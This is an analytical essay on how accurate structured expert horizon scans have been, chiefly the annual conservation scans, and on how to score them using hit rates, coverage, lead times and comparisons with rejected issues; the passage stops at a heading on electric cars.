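# How accurate structured expert horizon scans have been, and what their record means for AI risk

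## How a structured horizon scan works

A horizon scan is a structured search for developments that could matter greatly to a field but that few people in the field have noticed yet. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) describes them as "potentially significant medium- to long-term threats and opportunities". A panel of experts gathers candidates, scores them, discusses the most promising and publishes a short final list. Each candidate, called an "issue", is a single development that its proposer describes in about 200 words. One issue on the 2026 list for conservation is the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones leave behind in Ukraine, which can trap birds and mammals. Another is the chance that weight-loss drugs will cut demand for beef and so for pasture.

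Horizon scanning comes out of futures studies and is usually the first step in a longer process. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, distinguishes it from foresight, the wider activity in which the people concerned debate possible futures and prepare decisions. Scanning supplies the raw signals for that debate. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, list users including the US Forest Service, Britain's environment department and a government centre in Singapore. They also note that scanning has spread to the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Expert panels have since applied related methods to artificial intelligence, and the record of older scans gives some indication of how much weight to give the newer lists.

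The best-documented model is the annual scan of issues for global conservation, which the Cambridge ecologist William Sutherland and a changing panel have run since 2009. *Conservation issues on the horizon*, by Sutherland and Ockendon, traces the scan to President George W. Bush's announcement of a programme to introduce biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, which the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harm, which became apparent only much later. The organisers thought the profession could have foreseen the policy if anyone had been looking. The scan they set up in response had an annual budget of only £9,000 at the time of its tenth edition.

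A horizon scan is meant to give early warning. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) puts preparedness ahead of accuracy as the goal. That is reasonable, since a warning that leads governments to prevent a threat has succeeded even though the threat never arrives, but accuracy still matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money based on a list. In the 2014 edition, the organisers, Sutherland and colleagues, wrote that one can judge a scan partly by whether its topics became major issues over the following years or decades.

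### The 2026 scan, step by step

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, reports the seventeenth edition of the scan, which *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* put online in December 2025. The panel had 26 members: scientists, conservation practitioners and policy makers. Each submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They drew on their own reading and canvassed colleagues in conversation, by email and on social media, reaching an estimated 700 people. This estimate is rough because a post to a large audience counted as one contact unless several people answered it. The paper credits people outside the panel with five of the 15 issues on the final list.

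The members submitted 96 issues. The organisers set six aside as out of scope and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left a long list of 88. All six rejected issues concerned the current political realignment of funding, and the same paper describes record global cuts in funding for science, conservation and development aid. The six failed the test for a horizon issue because the cuts were already happening and everybody in the field was discussing them, not because the issues were unimportant. The final list therefore shouldn't be read as the 15 gravest threats to nature.

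In the first round of scoring, each member, working alone and in confidence, gave every issue a single number from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and its potential impact on global biodiversity conservation. People tire by the end of such a long list, so the organisers prepared it in three orders and assigned them at random. They then converted each member's scores to ranks from 1 to 88, because with raw scores, a member who used the whole scale would have far more influence on the result than one who put everything between 400 and 600.

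The organisers then merged another two similar issues. They dropped one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered, and replaced them with the next two in the ranking. They also flagged three issues as too well known. Members could ask to bring back an eliminated issue, and they brought back one. Thirty-five issues went forward.

Before the workshop, each member received four or five of the 35 issues to investigate, none of them their own. The panel met in September 2025, with 23 people in the room and three online, and discussed the issues one at a time. After each discussion, members scored the issue again from 1 to 1000, using the same criteria. The organisers waited until the end of the day to convert the scores to ranks and reveal the 15 issues with the best median rank. Contributors had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues, which the panel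 examined more sceptically, and neither made the final list.

Earlier editions used the mean instead of the median. Suppose five members rank one issue 1, 30, 31, 33 and 34, where 1 is best, and rank a second issue 24, 26, 27, 28 and 35. The first issue has the better mean (25.8 against 28) only because one member ranked it first, but the second has the better median (27 against 31), so the present rule favors it.

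The procedure has kept the same basic form over the years, but its scale has grown. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) provides the figures for the 2011 edition, and *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues) provides those for 2025.

| Edition | Panel | People consulted | Issues scored | Issues discussed | Basis of final choice | Issues published |
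|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25 | 158 | 71 | 35, plus any the panel restored | mean rank, then consensus | 15 |
| 2014 | 20 | at least 369 | 81 | 43 | mean rank | 15 |
| 2025 | 32 | over 600 | 92 | 36 | median rank | 15 |
| 2026 | 26 | about 700 | 88 | 35 | median rank | 15 |

The last column is always fifteen because that number is a quota. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how many serious developments are coming in a given year, and the issue ranked sixteenth may have been nearly as strong as the fifteenth.

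### The familiarity filter

Members also report whether they had already heard of each issue. If more than 55% of them had, which means at least 15 people on a panel of 26, the issue's novelty is in question, but it is not automatically dropped. Sutherland and colleagues explain that in the 2025 edition, the organisers asked the proposer of any such issue for a sentence saying what was new about it. An old subject can therefore survive if something about it has changed sharply. Conservationists have worried about deep-sea mining for many years, but the 2026 list includes it because the proposal concerned the collapse of microbial communities around the mineral deposits.

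The novelty filter in a horizon scan depends on what the panel already knows, so a subject familiar to engineers can still count as novel to a panel of ecologists. The 2016 conservation list, for example, included artificial superintelligence, which AI researchers had already been debating for a long time.

### Why nobody argues for their own issue alone

The person who proposes an issue usually knows most about it and wants it to succeed. Several rules limit that advantage. In the 2010 workshop, only the organiser knew who had proposed what, and Sutherland and colleagues asked the proposer to stay silent until two other people had spoken. By the 2014 edition, the proposer could not be among the first three speakers. Assigning issues to participants before the workshop also limits the proposer's advantage. If 26 people take four or five issues each, each of the 35 issues gets roughly three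 or four readers who have no stake in it and have looked for evidence on both sides. Wintle and colleagues add that organisers usually pick readers who are not experts in the subject, hoping they have fewer preconceptions, and rely on the experts to speak up anyway. Proposers can still contribute to the discussion, though not frame it, and in 2026 they brought notes on their own issues.

### What a score means

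The scale combines novelty and likely impact in a single score. In the 2014 edition, a score of 1 meant that an issue was either well known, or poorly known but unlikely to have substantial environmental effects. A score of 1000 meant that it was poorly known and likely to have them. A low score is therefore ambiguous, because a well-known issue with severe effects could receive the same score as an obscure issue with trivial ones.

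The panel never states a probability, though its members do consider likelihood. Wintle and colleagues list plausibility among the requirements for a good candidate, and in 2014 the members who researched each issue also assessed its chance of becoming prominent. But those judgements are folded into a single score, and the published list gives no figure for any issue. The 2014 paper did not print its 15 issues in rank order. Participants in an earlier scan for the United Kingdom, which Sutherland and colleagues describe, scored each issue on four separate nine-point scales for how likely it was to be imminent, how large its effect would be, how novel it was, and whether it deserved a place on the list. Even there, the first scale was a rating from low to high and did not correspond to percentages.

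The organisers leave probability out of the final list because an improbable issue may still deserve a place if its effects would be large enough, and they do not expect every topic to become prominent. This is a sensible policy for early warning. But without stated probabilities, one issue that comes to nothing does not prove that the panel made a mistake, and readers cannot check the panel's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

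### Where the Delphi method came from

The organisers call their procedure a modified Delphi technique. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, developed the original around 1950. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Dalkey and Helmer described the experiment in a 1963 journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They aimed to get the most reliable consensus they could from a group through repeated questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between.

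Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reduces the method to three features. The experts answer individually, and nobody learns who said what. They answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The group's opinion is a statistic, such as the median, so nobody has to negotiate a common text. The designers wanted to avoid open discussion because people in meetings yield to a glib speaker or to the majority, and dislike abandoning a view they have stated in public.

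Dalkey also found that answers usually converge from one round to the next, but a group can converge on a wrong answer. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He was reviewing exercises run entirely by questionnaire. The conservation scan keeps the private scoring and repeated rounds, but between rounds it adds a day of the face-to-face argument that RAND's designers had tried to remove. Sackman's criticism therefore does not necessarily apply to it, and neither do any good results from other Delphi studies.

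### Exercises that resemble a horizon scan

Several other kinds of expert list look much like a scan on the page, and some go by the same name.

A watch list names particular things that will or will not turn up, such as a species that may establish itself in a new country. Wintle and colleagues cite an exercise in which experts compared invasive species that might reach the United Kingdom and threaten its wildlife, much as they would in a risk assessment. The issues in a conservation scan are less clearly defined. For example, the 2026 list includes "Changes in light penetration in the world's oceans", which has no specific point at which it can be said to have arrived.

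In a Delphi forecast with dates, a panel of experts estimates when developments will happen. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) put four rounds of questionnaires to six panels, with 82 respondents in all. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first listed 49 inventions that the world needed and might get within 50 years. Each expert then spread the probability of each item over a series of time intervals, and the researchers used those answers to work out the year by which that expert thought the item had an even chance of existing. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. Forecasts like this can be checked once the dates have passed, but the method has a narrower scope, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected". Horizon scans do look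 for the unexpected, but they don't predict dates.

Lists of research priorities consist of questions, which researchers can answer or neglect but which cannot come true. The organisers of the conservation scan have also compiled many such lists, and in their 2011 methods paper they require each question to have a factual answer that a research team could realistically find. For BioAgora's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026), written for the European Commission, an expert panel reduced more than 8,000 knowledge gaps to 127 questions. A list of this kind may still be called a horizon scan, as it was when Antarctic scientists cut about 1,000 submissions to 80 scientific questions.

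Rankings of known risks have no novelty test. The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report*, which Wintle and colleagues class as expert opinion by vote or survey, asks respondents about dangers that most of them could name unprompted. The conservation panel ruled out funding cuts before it scored anything, but they could have come near the top of a ranking like this.

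## How to score a past scan

The published list sets no date or threshold for any issue, so anyone scoring an old scan has to write their own test.

The choice of test can greatly change the result. *Ten Years On*, the organisers' review of their first conservation scan (2009), put five of the 15 topics in the top group for effects, six in a moderate group and one in a low group, and found that three had not emerged. The panel was right about 11 topics (73%) if "moderate" counts as success, and about five (33%) if it doesn't.

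### What counts as materialised

An issue has materialised if it reached a stated level of effect by a stated date. The easiest evidence to collect is attention, which the evaluator measures by counting the scientific papers and news stories that mention the topic before and after the scan. But researchers can neglect an important subject for years. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) used a questionnaire to judge how relevant each question was and counted review articles to see how much work it had attracted. Some questions that respondents thought highly relevant, including several on freshwater ecosystems, had attracted few reviews, so a count of papers would have made those subjects look minor.

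Measured effects are better evidence where they are available. Eriksson, von Euler and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Swedish Early Awareness and Alert System*, checked a service that identifies important new medicines before they reach the market. They used national sales in the second year after authorisation, so the result did not depend on anyone's memory or opinion. But sales measure only economic impact, so a cheap drug that changed treatment would have scored low. Most conservation issues have no equivalent figure.

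Experts can be asked to judge how any issue turned out. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) used this method in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* to evaluate Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the health service about new technologies. Experts judged each technology's impact three to five years after the centre's prediction. Simpson and colleagues call this an imperfect standard that may bias the results. One likely source of bias is that judges who know an issue was published may look harder for signs that it mattered. An evaluator can reduce this bias by recruiting judges from outside the original panel and giving them published and rejected issues in one shuffled list.

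The review of the 2009 scan combined several of these approaches. According to Wintle and colleagues, it included a short literature review for each topic, counts of papers and news articles over time, and Delphi-style scores for how much each topic's importance had changed.

Judges will also disagree, even on simpler questions. In *Scanning the horizon*, a systematic review of scanning methods in health care by Hines, Yu and colleagues, two researchers independently decided which papers to include. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a change in the oceans has "materialised" is surely harder than deciding whether a paper is about horizon scanning. Anyone scoring a past scan should therefore use at least two judges and publish how often they agreed.

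The deadline for scoring a scan should come from the scan. The 2026 conservation panel looked for issues that might matter within five to ten years, so an evaluator could not fairly call any of them a failure in 2028. Waiting until 2050 would be too generous, because any list has more successes the longer the evaluator waits. For the same reason, comparing two scans is fair only if both are scored after the same number of years.

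### Vague issues and averted issues

Broad issues have an advantage both when a panel first scores them and when someone later checks the scan's accuracy. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports a scan with 27 participants, notes that a very broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many narrower ones and so typically scores higher than a specific one. Years later, any of those narrower developments could make the broad issue look like a success, so a panel could raise its apparent accuracy just by choosing vaguer titles.

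The evaluator can limit this by writing down, from the original text alone and before collecting any evidence, what would have had to happen for each issue to count as having materialised. If two people cannot agree on that criterion, the issue is too vague to score, and the scan's overall score should be a range. For example, if three of 15 issues are too vague and six of the other 12 materialised, the share that materialised is between 40% (6 of 15) and 60% (9 of 15).

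An averted issue is one that did not materialise because someone acted to prevent it. Counting it as an error penalises a useful warning, but if the organisers may call any non-event "averted", no false alarm can count against them. Simpson and colleagues had this problem with the British centre, whose main purpose was to help control the adoption and spread of new technologies. A good warning from the centre could reduce the impact that the evaluators were looking for.

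A workable rule is to classify an issue as averted only if there is evidence that the threat was growing and a record that a specific action, such as a ban, stopped it. The action need not have been a response to the scan, because the warning was accurate either way. Wintle and colleagues point out that a scan's influence is hard to trace because policy makers blend many sources without crediting them. The evaluator can then report the result twice, once counting averted issues as failures and once leaving them out.

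Publishing a scan can also raise its score. A prominent list prompts papers and news stories about its topics, so a score based on attention to those topics partly measures the scan's publicity.

### Hit rate, coverage and lead time

Once the evaluator has decided which issues materialised, three measures describe how the scan did:

hit rate = published issues that materialised ÷ all published issues

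coverage = major developments that were on the list ÷ all major developments in the field

lead time = date when an issue materialised − date when the scan was published

Readers can use the hit rate to judge how seriously to take a listed issue, and coverage to judge how safe it is to ignore everything else. Coverage matters more to an organisation that plans only for the listed issues. It is also much harder to calculate, because somebody has to compile all the major developments, ideally without having seen the scan, and apply the same scope and threshold to them as to the listed issues. Conservation has no ready-made register of developments, but medicine does. Eriksson and colleagues used all 253 new medicines that the European Medicines Agency processed between 2010 and 2015.

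A scan can usually improve its coverage by listing more, at the expense of its hit rate. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* measured both at Germany's Robert Koch Institute, where staff search online articles for early signs of epidemics. Over two weeks in 2023, their daily reports contained 20 such signals. A narrow selection of 1,138 articles picked up 15 of the 20 on the day, while a broad selection of 35,546 articles picked up 16. Coverage rose from 75% to 80%, but the number of signals per thousand articles fell from about 13 to about 0.5.

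Lead time can be measured only for issues that materialised, so a scan can have a long average lead time even if most of its issues came to nothing. How much lead time is enough depends on the user. Doos et al. (2016) describe an English centre that gave notice of drugs likely to have a significant impact within two to three years, which helped the body that appraises treatments for the health service to time its work. The centre kept in close contact with drug companies, and the study compared the companies' predicted licensing dates with the actual ones. That comparison tests how accurate the predicted dates were, whereas lead time measures only how early the warning came.

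### Why a hit rate needs a comparison

A hit rate of 60% means little without knowing how often similar topics materialise when no panel selects them. Panels look for subjects that a few researchers have just begun to discuss, and many of these attract more attention over the next decade whether or not a scan lists them. Wintle and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018, awareness of all 15 topics from the 2009 scan rose among 12 conservation organisations, including the three topics that had not emerged. If hits were scored by awareness, the panel would have a perfect hit rate, but a panel that had picked its topics at random might have one too.

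A fair comparison needs topics that experts proposed in the same year and for the same purpose, but that the panel did not publish. In any scan with a scored long list, the rejected issues meet these conditions. Wintle and colleagues put the final list at usually 10–30% of the items submitted, so the rejected group is roughly two to nine times as large as the final list. The 2011, 2014, 2025 and 2026 conservation scans scored 332 issues in total and published 60, which leaves about 270 for comparison.

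Take an invented scan that scored 90 issues and published 15:

| | Issues | Materialised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Rejected | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| Whole long list | 90 | 24 | 27% |

The published issues materialised three times as often as the rejected ones. If the panel had picked 15 issues at random, four would have materialised on average, and nine or more would have done so only about three times in 1,000. The panel could therefore tell promising issues from weak ones. If 60% of the rejected issues had materialised too, the published list would have had the same hit rate, but the panel would have shown no skill in choosing.

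Now suppose that another 16 major developments occurred that nobody had submitted. Together with the 9 published and 15 rejected, that makes 40. The final list covered 9 of the 40 (22.5%), and the long list covered 24 (60%). The final list missed 31, 16 because nobody submitted them and 15 because the panel voted them out.

The quota explains much of the loss at voting. The long list contained 24 of the developments, but the final list had room for only 15, so even a perfect vote would have left out nine. Poor choices lost another six. To catch the 16 that nobody proposed, the organisers would have had to consult more people, or different ones. The hit rate measures none of these losses. The panel was fairly skilful, but an organisation that relied on its list would still have been surprised by 31 of the 40 developments.

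A single scan is often too small for a firm verdict. If six of the published issues and 18 of the rejected ones had materialised, the rates would be 40% and 24%, but picking the published issues at random would do at least that well about one time in six. Pooling several editions would give a much clearer answer.

The rejected issues are an imperfect comparison group. Some rank low only because everyone already knows about them, and well-known threats are often the most likely to materialise. These issues raise the rejected group's success rate and make the panel look worse than it was. An evaluator who has the panel's familiarity answers could correct for this by comparing issues that were about equally well known. Publicity has the opposite effect because only the published issues receive it, which is another reason to prefer measured effects to counts of papers.

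### Studies that have used the rejected items

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a scan of open-ended issues like those in conservation. The look-back at the 2009 scan followed only the 15 published topics. Health researchers have made the comparison for new drugs and other technologies by treating the scan as a medical test. Items the scanners selected count as positive results, and items they passed over count as negative ones. The hit rate is then the test's "positive predictive value", and coverage is its "sensitivity".

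In a small Danish study, *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation* (2007), Douw and Vondeling asked six cancer specialists in 2000 which of 19 new cancer drugs would affect Danish health care over the next five years. They checked the answers in 2005.

| Study | Test of impact | Hit rate | Share of unselected items with impact | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | expert opinion after 3–5 years | 14% | 2% | 71% |
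| Eriksson and colleagues | sales in second year | 24.7% | 1.7% | 85.7% |
| Douw and Vondeling | impact within 5 years | 100% | 21% | 63% |

Scoring a scan requires checking the items it left out as well as its hit rate. The British centre had a poor hit rate, but the technologies it didn't select had an impact only 2% of the time, so its selections were informative. The Swedish service did better still. The medicines it prioritised were about 15 times as likely as the others to have a large economic impact, and it missed only three of the 21 that did. The Danish specialists were right about every drug they picked but missed 37% of the drugs that turned out to matter.

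Douw and Vondeling are generous in concluding that specialists can predict which drugs are unlikely to have an impact, because about one in five of the drugs the specialists dismissed had an impact. Their conclusion that health authorities should not rely on specialists to select drugs for evaluation is better supported.

These numbers are rough. The British coverage figure has a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%, a width that suggests very few of the technologies had a large impact, and the Danish study covered only 19 drugs. Scanning for drugs is also easier than scanning for threats to nature, since a new drug has a name and must pass through trials and a regulator before it reaches patients. The three studies show that the comparison is practical, but they are weak evidence of how well a conservation panel would do.

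### How rarely anyone checks

Wintle and colleagues write that assessing whether scans succeed in identifying emerging issues "has rarely been attempted", and call for research on the issues that scans missed. Health care has more evaluations than most fields, but still few. When Simpson and colleagues published their quantitative study of an early warning system's accuracy in 2004, they knew of no earlier one. In 2018, Eriksson and colleagues still described the evidence as limited. Hines and colleagues reviewed 101 publications, mostly on health and biomedicine, and could not recommend any one of the methods, partly because of "the limited assessment of their performance".

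Some evaluations measure something different. *Looking Back on 5 Years of Horizon Scanning in Oncology* (2016) measured whether users of a cancer-drug scan were satisfied with it, and they were. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* followed the topics that the Innovation Observatory, Britain's current national scanning centre for health, sent to the appraisal body between 2017 and 2021. Because it followed only those topics, it can't show whether the centre was right to hold back the others.

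Scanning reports often omit information a later evaluator would need. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) drew up what they believe is the first reporting checklist for health scans and tried it on 17 reports from the Innovation Observatory, where they work. Every report explained why the scan was done and what it would include. Only 9% of the reports to which the item applied listed technologies that had seemed eligible but were excluded, and none gave a protocol or registration. The researchers say that confidentiality agreements sometimes prevent scanners from publishing a protocol.

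The finished checklist has 35 items, 28 of them mandatory. Listing the excluded technologies is optional, and no item covers when or how anyone will check what happened to the selected ones. A scan could satisfy every mandatory item and still leave a future evaluator with nothing to compare its hit rate against.

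## What became of the issues in the conservation scans

*Ten Years On* is the fullest check on any conservation scan because it covers every issue on the list instead of a selection. The list came from the first panel, which met in Cambridge in September 2009. Its 23 members cut 61 issues to 41 for discussion and then to 15, as Sutherland, Clout and colleagues describe in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. They scored issues from 1 to 10, a narrower scale than later panels used, but otherwise worked in much the same way.

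Several of the issues were technologies, including synthetic meat, bacteria with laboratory-built genomes, mobile phones as environmental sensors, nanosilver (tiny silver particles added to products to kill microbes), biochar (charcoal dug into soil to store carbon) and particles released into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Others were changes in nature, such as microplastic pollution, the loss of oxygen from the oceans, the spread of Indo-Pacific lionfish through the Caribbean, and volcanic eruptions under thinning polar ice.

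### The first scan after ten years

According to Wintle and colleagues, the reviewers used literature reviews, article counts and Delphi-style scores. The literature reviews would show real effects. The article counts started before 2009, which helps to show whether interest was already rising when the panel chose a topic.

They judged that five topics had widespread effects, six had moderate effects and one had low effects, while three had not emerged. With only 15 topics, these results are imprecise. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, gives the following ranges:

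| Definition of success | Topics | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |
| Widespread or moderate effects | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48% to 89% |

The intervals treat the 15 topics as a sample of what a panel like this would pick. They don't account for mistaken verdicts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The review's abstract lists three of the five topics with widespread effects: microplastics, synthetic meat and mobile sensing. Sutherland and Ockendon include changes in denitrifying bacteria among the weak performers, as a topic that had not grown in importance. These bacteria live in the sediment of estuaries and coastal seas and turn nitrogen pollution into harmless gas. The 2009 panel was reacting to sediment cores from one place, Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island, where the sediment had switched from removing nitrogen to adding it. The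 panel suggested that the same might be happening in other estuaries, such as those of the northern Bering Sea. To be early, a scan has to work from thin evidence like this, and some of the signals will turn out to be local.

Later accounts of the review are more favourable than the review was. Sutherland and Ockendon write that "almost all" of the issues had grown in importance, but the review found that three of the 15 had not emerged at all. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes the top five as "major global issues", which is fair for microplastics but generous for synthetic meat.

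### How far to trust the verdicts

*Ten Years On* had nine authors, eight of whom had been on the 2009 panel, so they were largely assessing their own work. They had published evidence on each topic, which limits how far bias could shift a verdict. But the line between a moderate effect and a low one is a matter of judgement, and reclassifying two topics from moderate to low would cut the broader success rate from 73% to 60%. The review also left out the 46 issues that the panel had rejected, which could have served as a comparison group.

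A second difficulty is that the top category, "widespread salience and effects", combines the attention an issue receives with the effects it has. Two of the three kinds of evidence mainly reflect attention, since article counts measure it directly and expert scores of "importance" are likely to follow it. The number of scientific papers also grows each year in most fields, so a rising count is weak evidence of growing attention unless it outpaces the literature as a whole.

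The original text on synthetic meat allows a fairly definite test, because the panel said what would have to happen for nature to benefit. If synthetic meat became commonplace and protein production moved from farmland and oceans into factories, demand for agricultural land and pressure on fish stocks could fall. Cost estimates at the time ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 per kilogram.

That move into factories has not happened on a scale that would help nature, so synthetic meat as the 2009 panel described it had not materialised by 2026. Sutherland, Bennett and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, still called food production a major driver of biodiversity loss, and expected growing demand for high-protein food, including meat, to make it worse. The 2026 panel hoped that weight-loss drugs might slow the expansion of pasture. The survey of conservation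 organisations described below fits this reading. Awareness rose most for synthetic meat and one other topic, but synthetic meat was not one of the two topics on which the organisations most increased their work.

The 2009 panel's warning about microplastics has held up better. The panel wrote that world production of plastic resins had grown about 25-fold in 40 years, that less than 5% of the material was recovered, and that the fragments were spreading through soils and sediments. It called the effects on wildlife poorly understood but saw considerable potential for toxicity. In the 2026 edition, Sutherland and colleagues describe plastic pollution as extensive on land and in water, and expect it to keep rising even if governments act quickly. They also mention microplastics, without explaining the term, as one of the hazards of abandoned drone cable. The issue has clearly materialised,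 judging by its spread and prominence. A stricter test would require measured declines in wildlife, which neither the 2009 text nor the 2026 one reports.

Without synthetic meat in the top group, four of the 15 topics had widespread effects (27%, with an interval from 11% to 52%). Applying the stricter test to microplastics as well would leave three (20%). Both figures are lower than the original result but within its statistical uncertainty.

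### Issues that were already under way

Some of the 2009 issues needed much less foresight than others, and lionfish are the clearest case. The 2009 paper reports that people had first recorded lionfish off the eastern United States in 1992, and that the fish had since established themselves throughout most of the northern Caribbean. Densities in the Bahamas exceeded 390 per hectare, against about 80 in the Red Sea, where the species is native. On experimental reefs, young lionfish had cut the number of young native fish joining the population by nearly 80%. Sutherland and Ockendon nonetheless give lionfish as an example of the specific kind of issue that tends to succeed, in contrast to vague or general ones.

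The invasion had therefore largely happened before the panel listed it. Listing it was still useful if it alerted conservationists who had not noticed the invasion, as many had not, but it should not count as a forecast. Ocean deoxygenation is similar, since the 2009 paper describes a decline in oxygen in tropical waters over the previous 50 years.

For synthetic meat or laboratory-made life, the panel had to guess whether the technology would leave the laboratory at all. A single hit rate mixes such issues with trends that had already begun. A panel could raise its rate by listing more of those trends, but it would give less warning. An evaluator can guard against this by recording how far each issue had developed when the scan appeared and counting only the change since then.

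### What conservation organisations had heard of

The survey of 12 conservation organisations measured how new the 2009 topics were to the people the scan was supposed to warn. Wintle and colleagues report that in the first of its two rounds, in 2010, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of using mobile phones to sense the environment.

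These percentages do not fit 12 organisations, because the nearest possible figures to 77% would be 75% and 83%. They do fit 13, since 10, 7 and 4 out of 13 round to 77%, 54% and 31%. One organisation may have answered in 2010 but not in 2018. Either way, the figures come from about a dozen replies, and the 95% interval around the 77% runs from 50% to 92%.

Even so, the result for microplastics is good evidence that the panel gave useful early notice of at least one large issue. At least half of such organisations probably did not know the term in 2010, and by 2018 microplastics were a mainstream concern on which they had greatly increased their work.

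The result for mobile sensing is weaker. Four of 13 organisations had not heard of it, which implies that nine (69%) had, well above the 55% limit in the current familiarity filter. The filter counts panel members rather than organisations, so the comparison is loose, but mobile sensing might not have passed.

Awareness is a poor test of accuracy because it rose for all 15 topics, and being asked about the topics in 2010 would itself have made some organisations aware of them. Involvement is a better measure because it requires an organisation's time or money. It rose most for microplastics and mobile sensing. The abstract of *Ten Years On* reports only that awareness and involvement increased "for most issues".

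### The shorter look-backs

The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the annual scan each include a box that looks back at the list from ten years earlier. None of the boxes covers the full list or gives scores. The table sorts the issues by how each box describes them, with the 2009 review for comparison. Some placings are debatable.

| Scan reviewed | Issues discussed | Grew or took effect | Unclear or still in development | Low effect, not emerged or averted | Not discussed |
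|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (full review) | 15 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2014 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 2015 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 2016 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Of the 22 issues covered in the three partial look-backs, 11 grew or took effect. But the three lists contained 45 issues, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 23 missing issues grew, to 76%, if all of them did. The boxes cannot narrow this range because they don't cover the missing issues.

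Choosing which issues to discuss afterwards also tends to inflate the apparent success rate. Suppose five issues on a list of 15 materialised, and the organisers write about all five and three of the others. A reader sees five successes out of eight, or 63%, when the true rate is 33%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an issue that grew gives the organisers new papers to cite and more to write about than one that faded.

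The organisers also favour old issues that connect to the new list. In the 2025 edition, Sutherland and colleagues begin with two issues from 2015 because they relate closely to that year's topics, and turn to a third because it "resonates" with another. Issues that came to nothing have no successors, so this approach is likely to leave them out. The paper describes its look-back as a summary of issues "correctly identified as increasing in impact", but the highlights section says the same look-back shows that many flagged issues do increase in importance. That finding partly reflects how the organisers chose the examples.

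At least six of the seven missing issues from 2015 can be identified from the original list in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2015*, by Sutherland, Clout and colleagues. One was underground coal gasification, in which operators set fire to a coal seam and pipe the resulting gas to the surface. The panel thought it might open up as much as 15 trillion tonnes of previously inaccessible coal. Others were plastics made from waste gases, chemicals that overwhelm insects' sense of smell, the loss of the slimy films of algae and bacteria that feed stream life, coral disease in the Indo-Pacific, and ways of raising farm yields with less environmental damage. An evaluator could check most of these, and coal gasification looks especially easy because the evaluator could check whether commercial plants exist.

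The box on the 2014 list gives the most candid account of the three. According to it, campaigns to remove invasive mammals from islands had become larger but fewer, probiotics to protect amphibians from disease were still in laboratory tests, self-spreading genetic systems to control invasive species had seen little use in the field, and fuel from seaweed "remains a possibility". Ten years may be too short to judge technologies like these, and an evaluator who scored them as failures in 2024 might have to revise the score later.

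One verdict in that box looks mistaken. Sutherland and colleagues conclude that a fungal disease of snakes had "seemingly not emerged", because researchers still classed it as an emerging infectious disease in 2021. But epidemiologists use that term for diseases that are newly appearing or spreading, so the label is not evidence that the disease failed to spread. The right test would be to compare the number of places and species affected in 2014 with the number in 2024.

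The successes cited in the look-backs tend to involve technology and policy, which leave records such as sales, laws and investment totals. Changes in nature are harder to follow, so a look-back can miss real changes because nobody was measuring them. For example, the 2015 panel expected new ecosystems on Antarctic shores as the ice retreats, but knowledge of life between the tide lines there "remains poor", according to the later paper.

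The 2015 paper includes an earlier, smaller look-back at how policy had responded to two issues. The first scan had raised nanosilver, and in 2014 a scientific committee of the European Commission published an opinion on its risks. The 2011 scan had raised nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2013 it became the seventh gas in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for reporting emissions. The second response is more substantial because it changed what companies are supposed to report, whereas the opinion on nanosilver recommended further research. The organisers do not claim credit for either response, and they think their choice of topics probably coincides with public and political awareness rather than causing it.

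By the same custom, the 2027 scan would look back on the 2017 list. A table of all 15 issues, with one line of evidence for each and "unknown" where nobody has measured anything, would fit on a page and remove most of the selection problem.

### Electric cars

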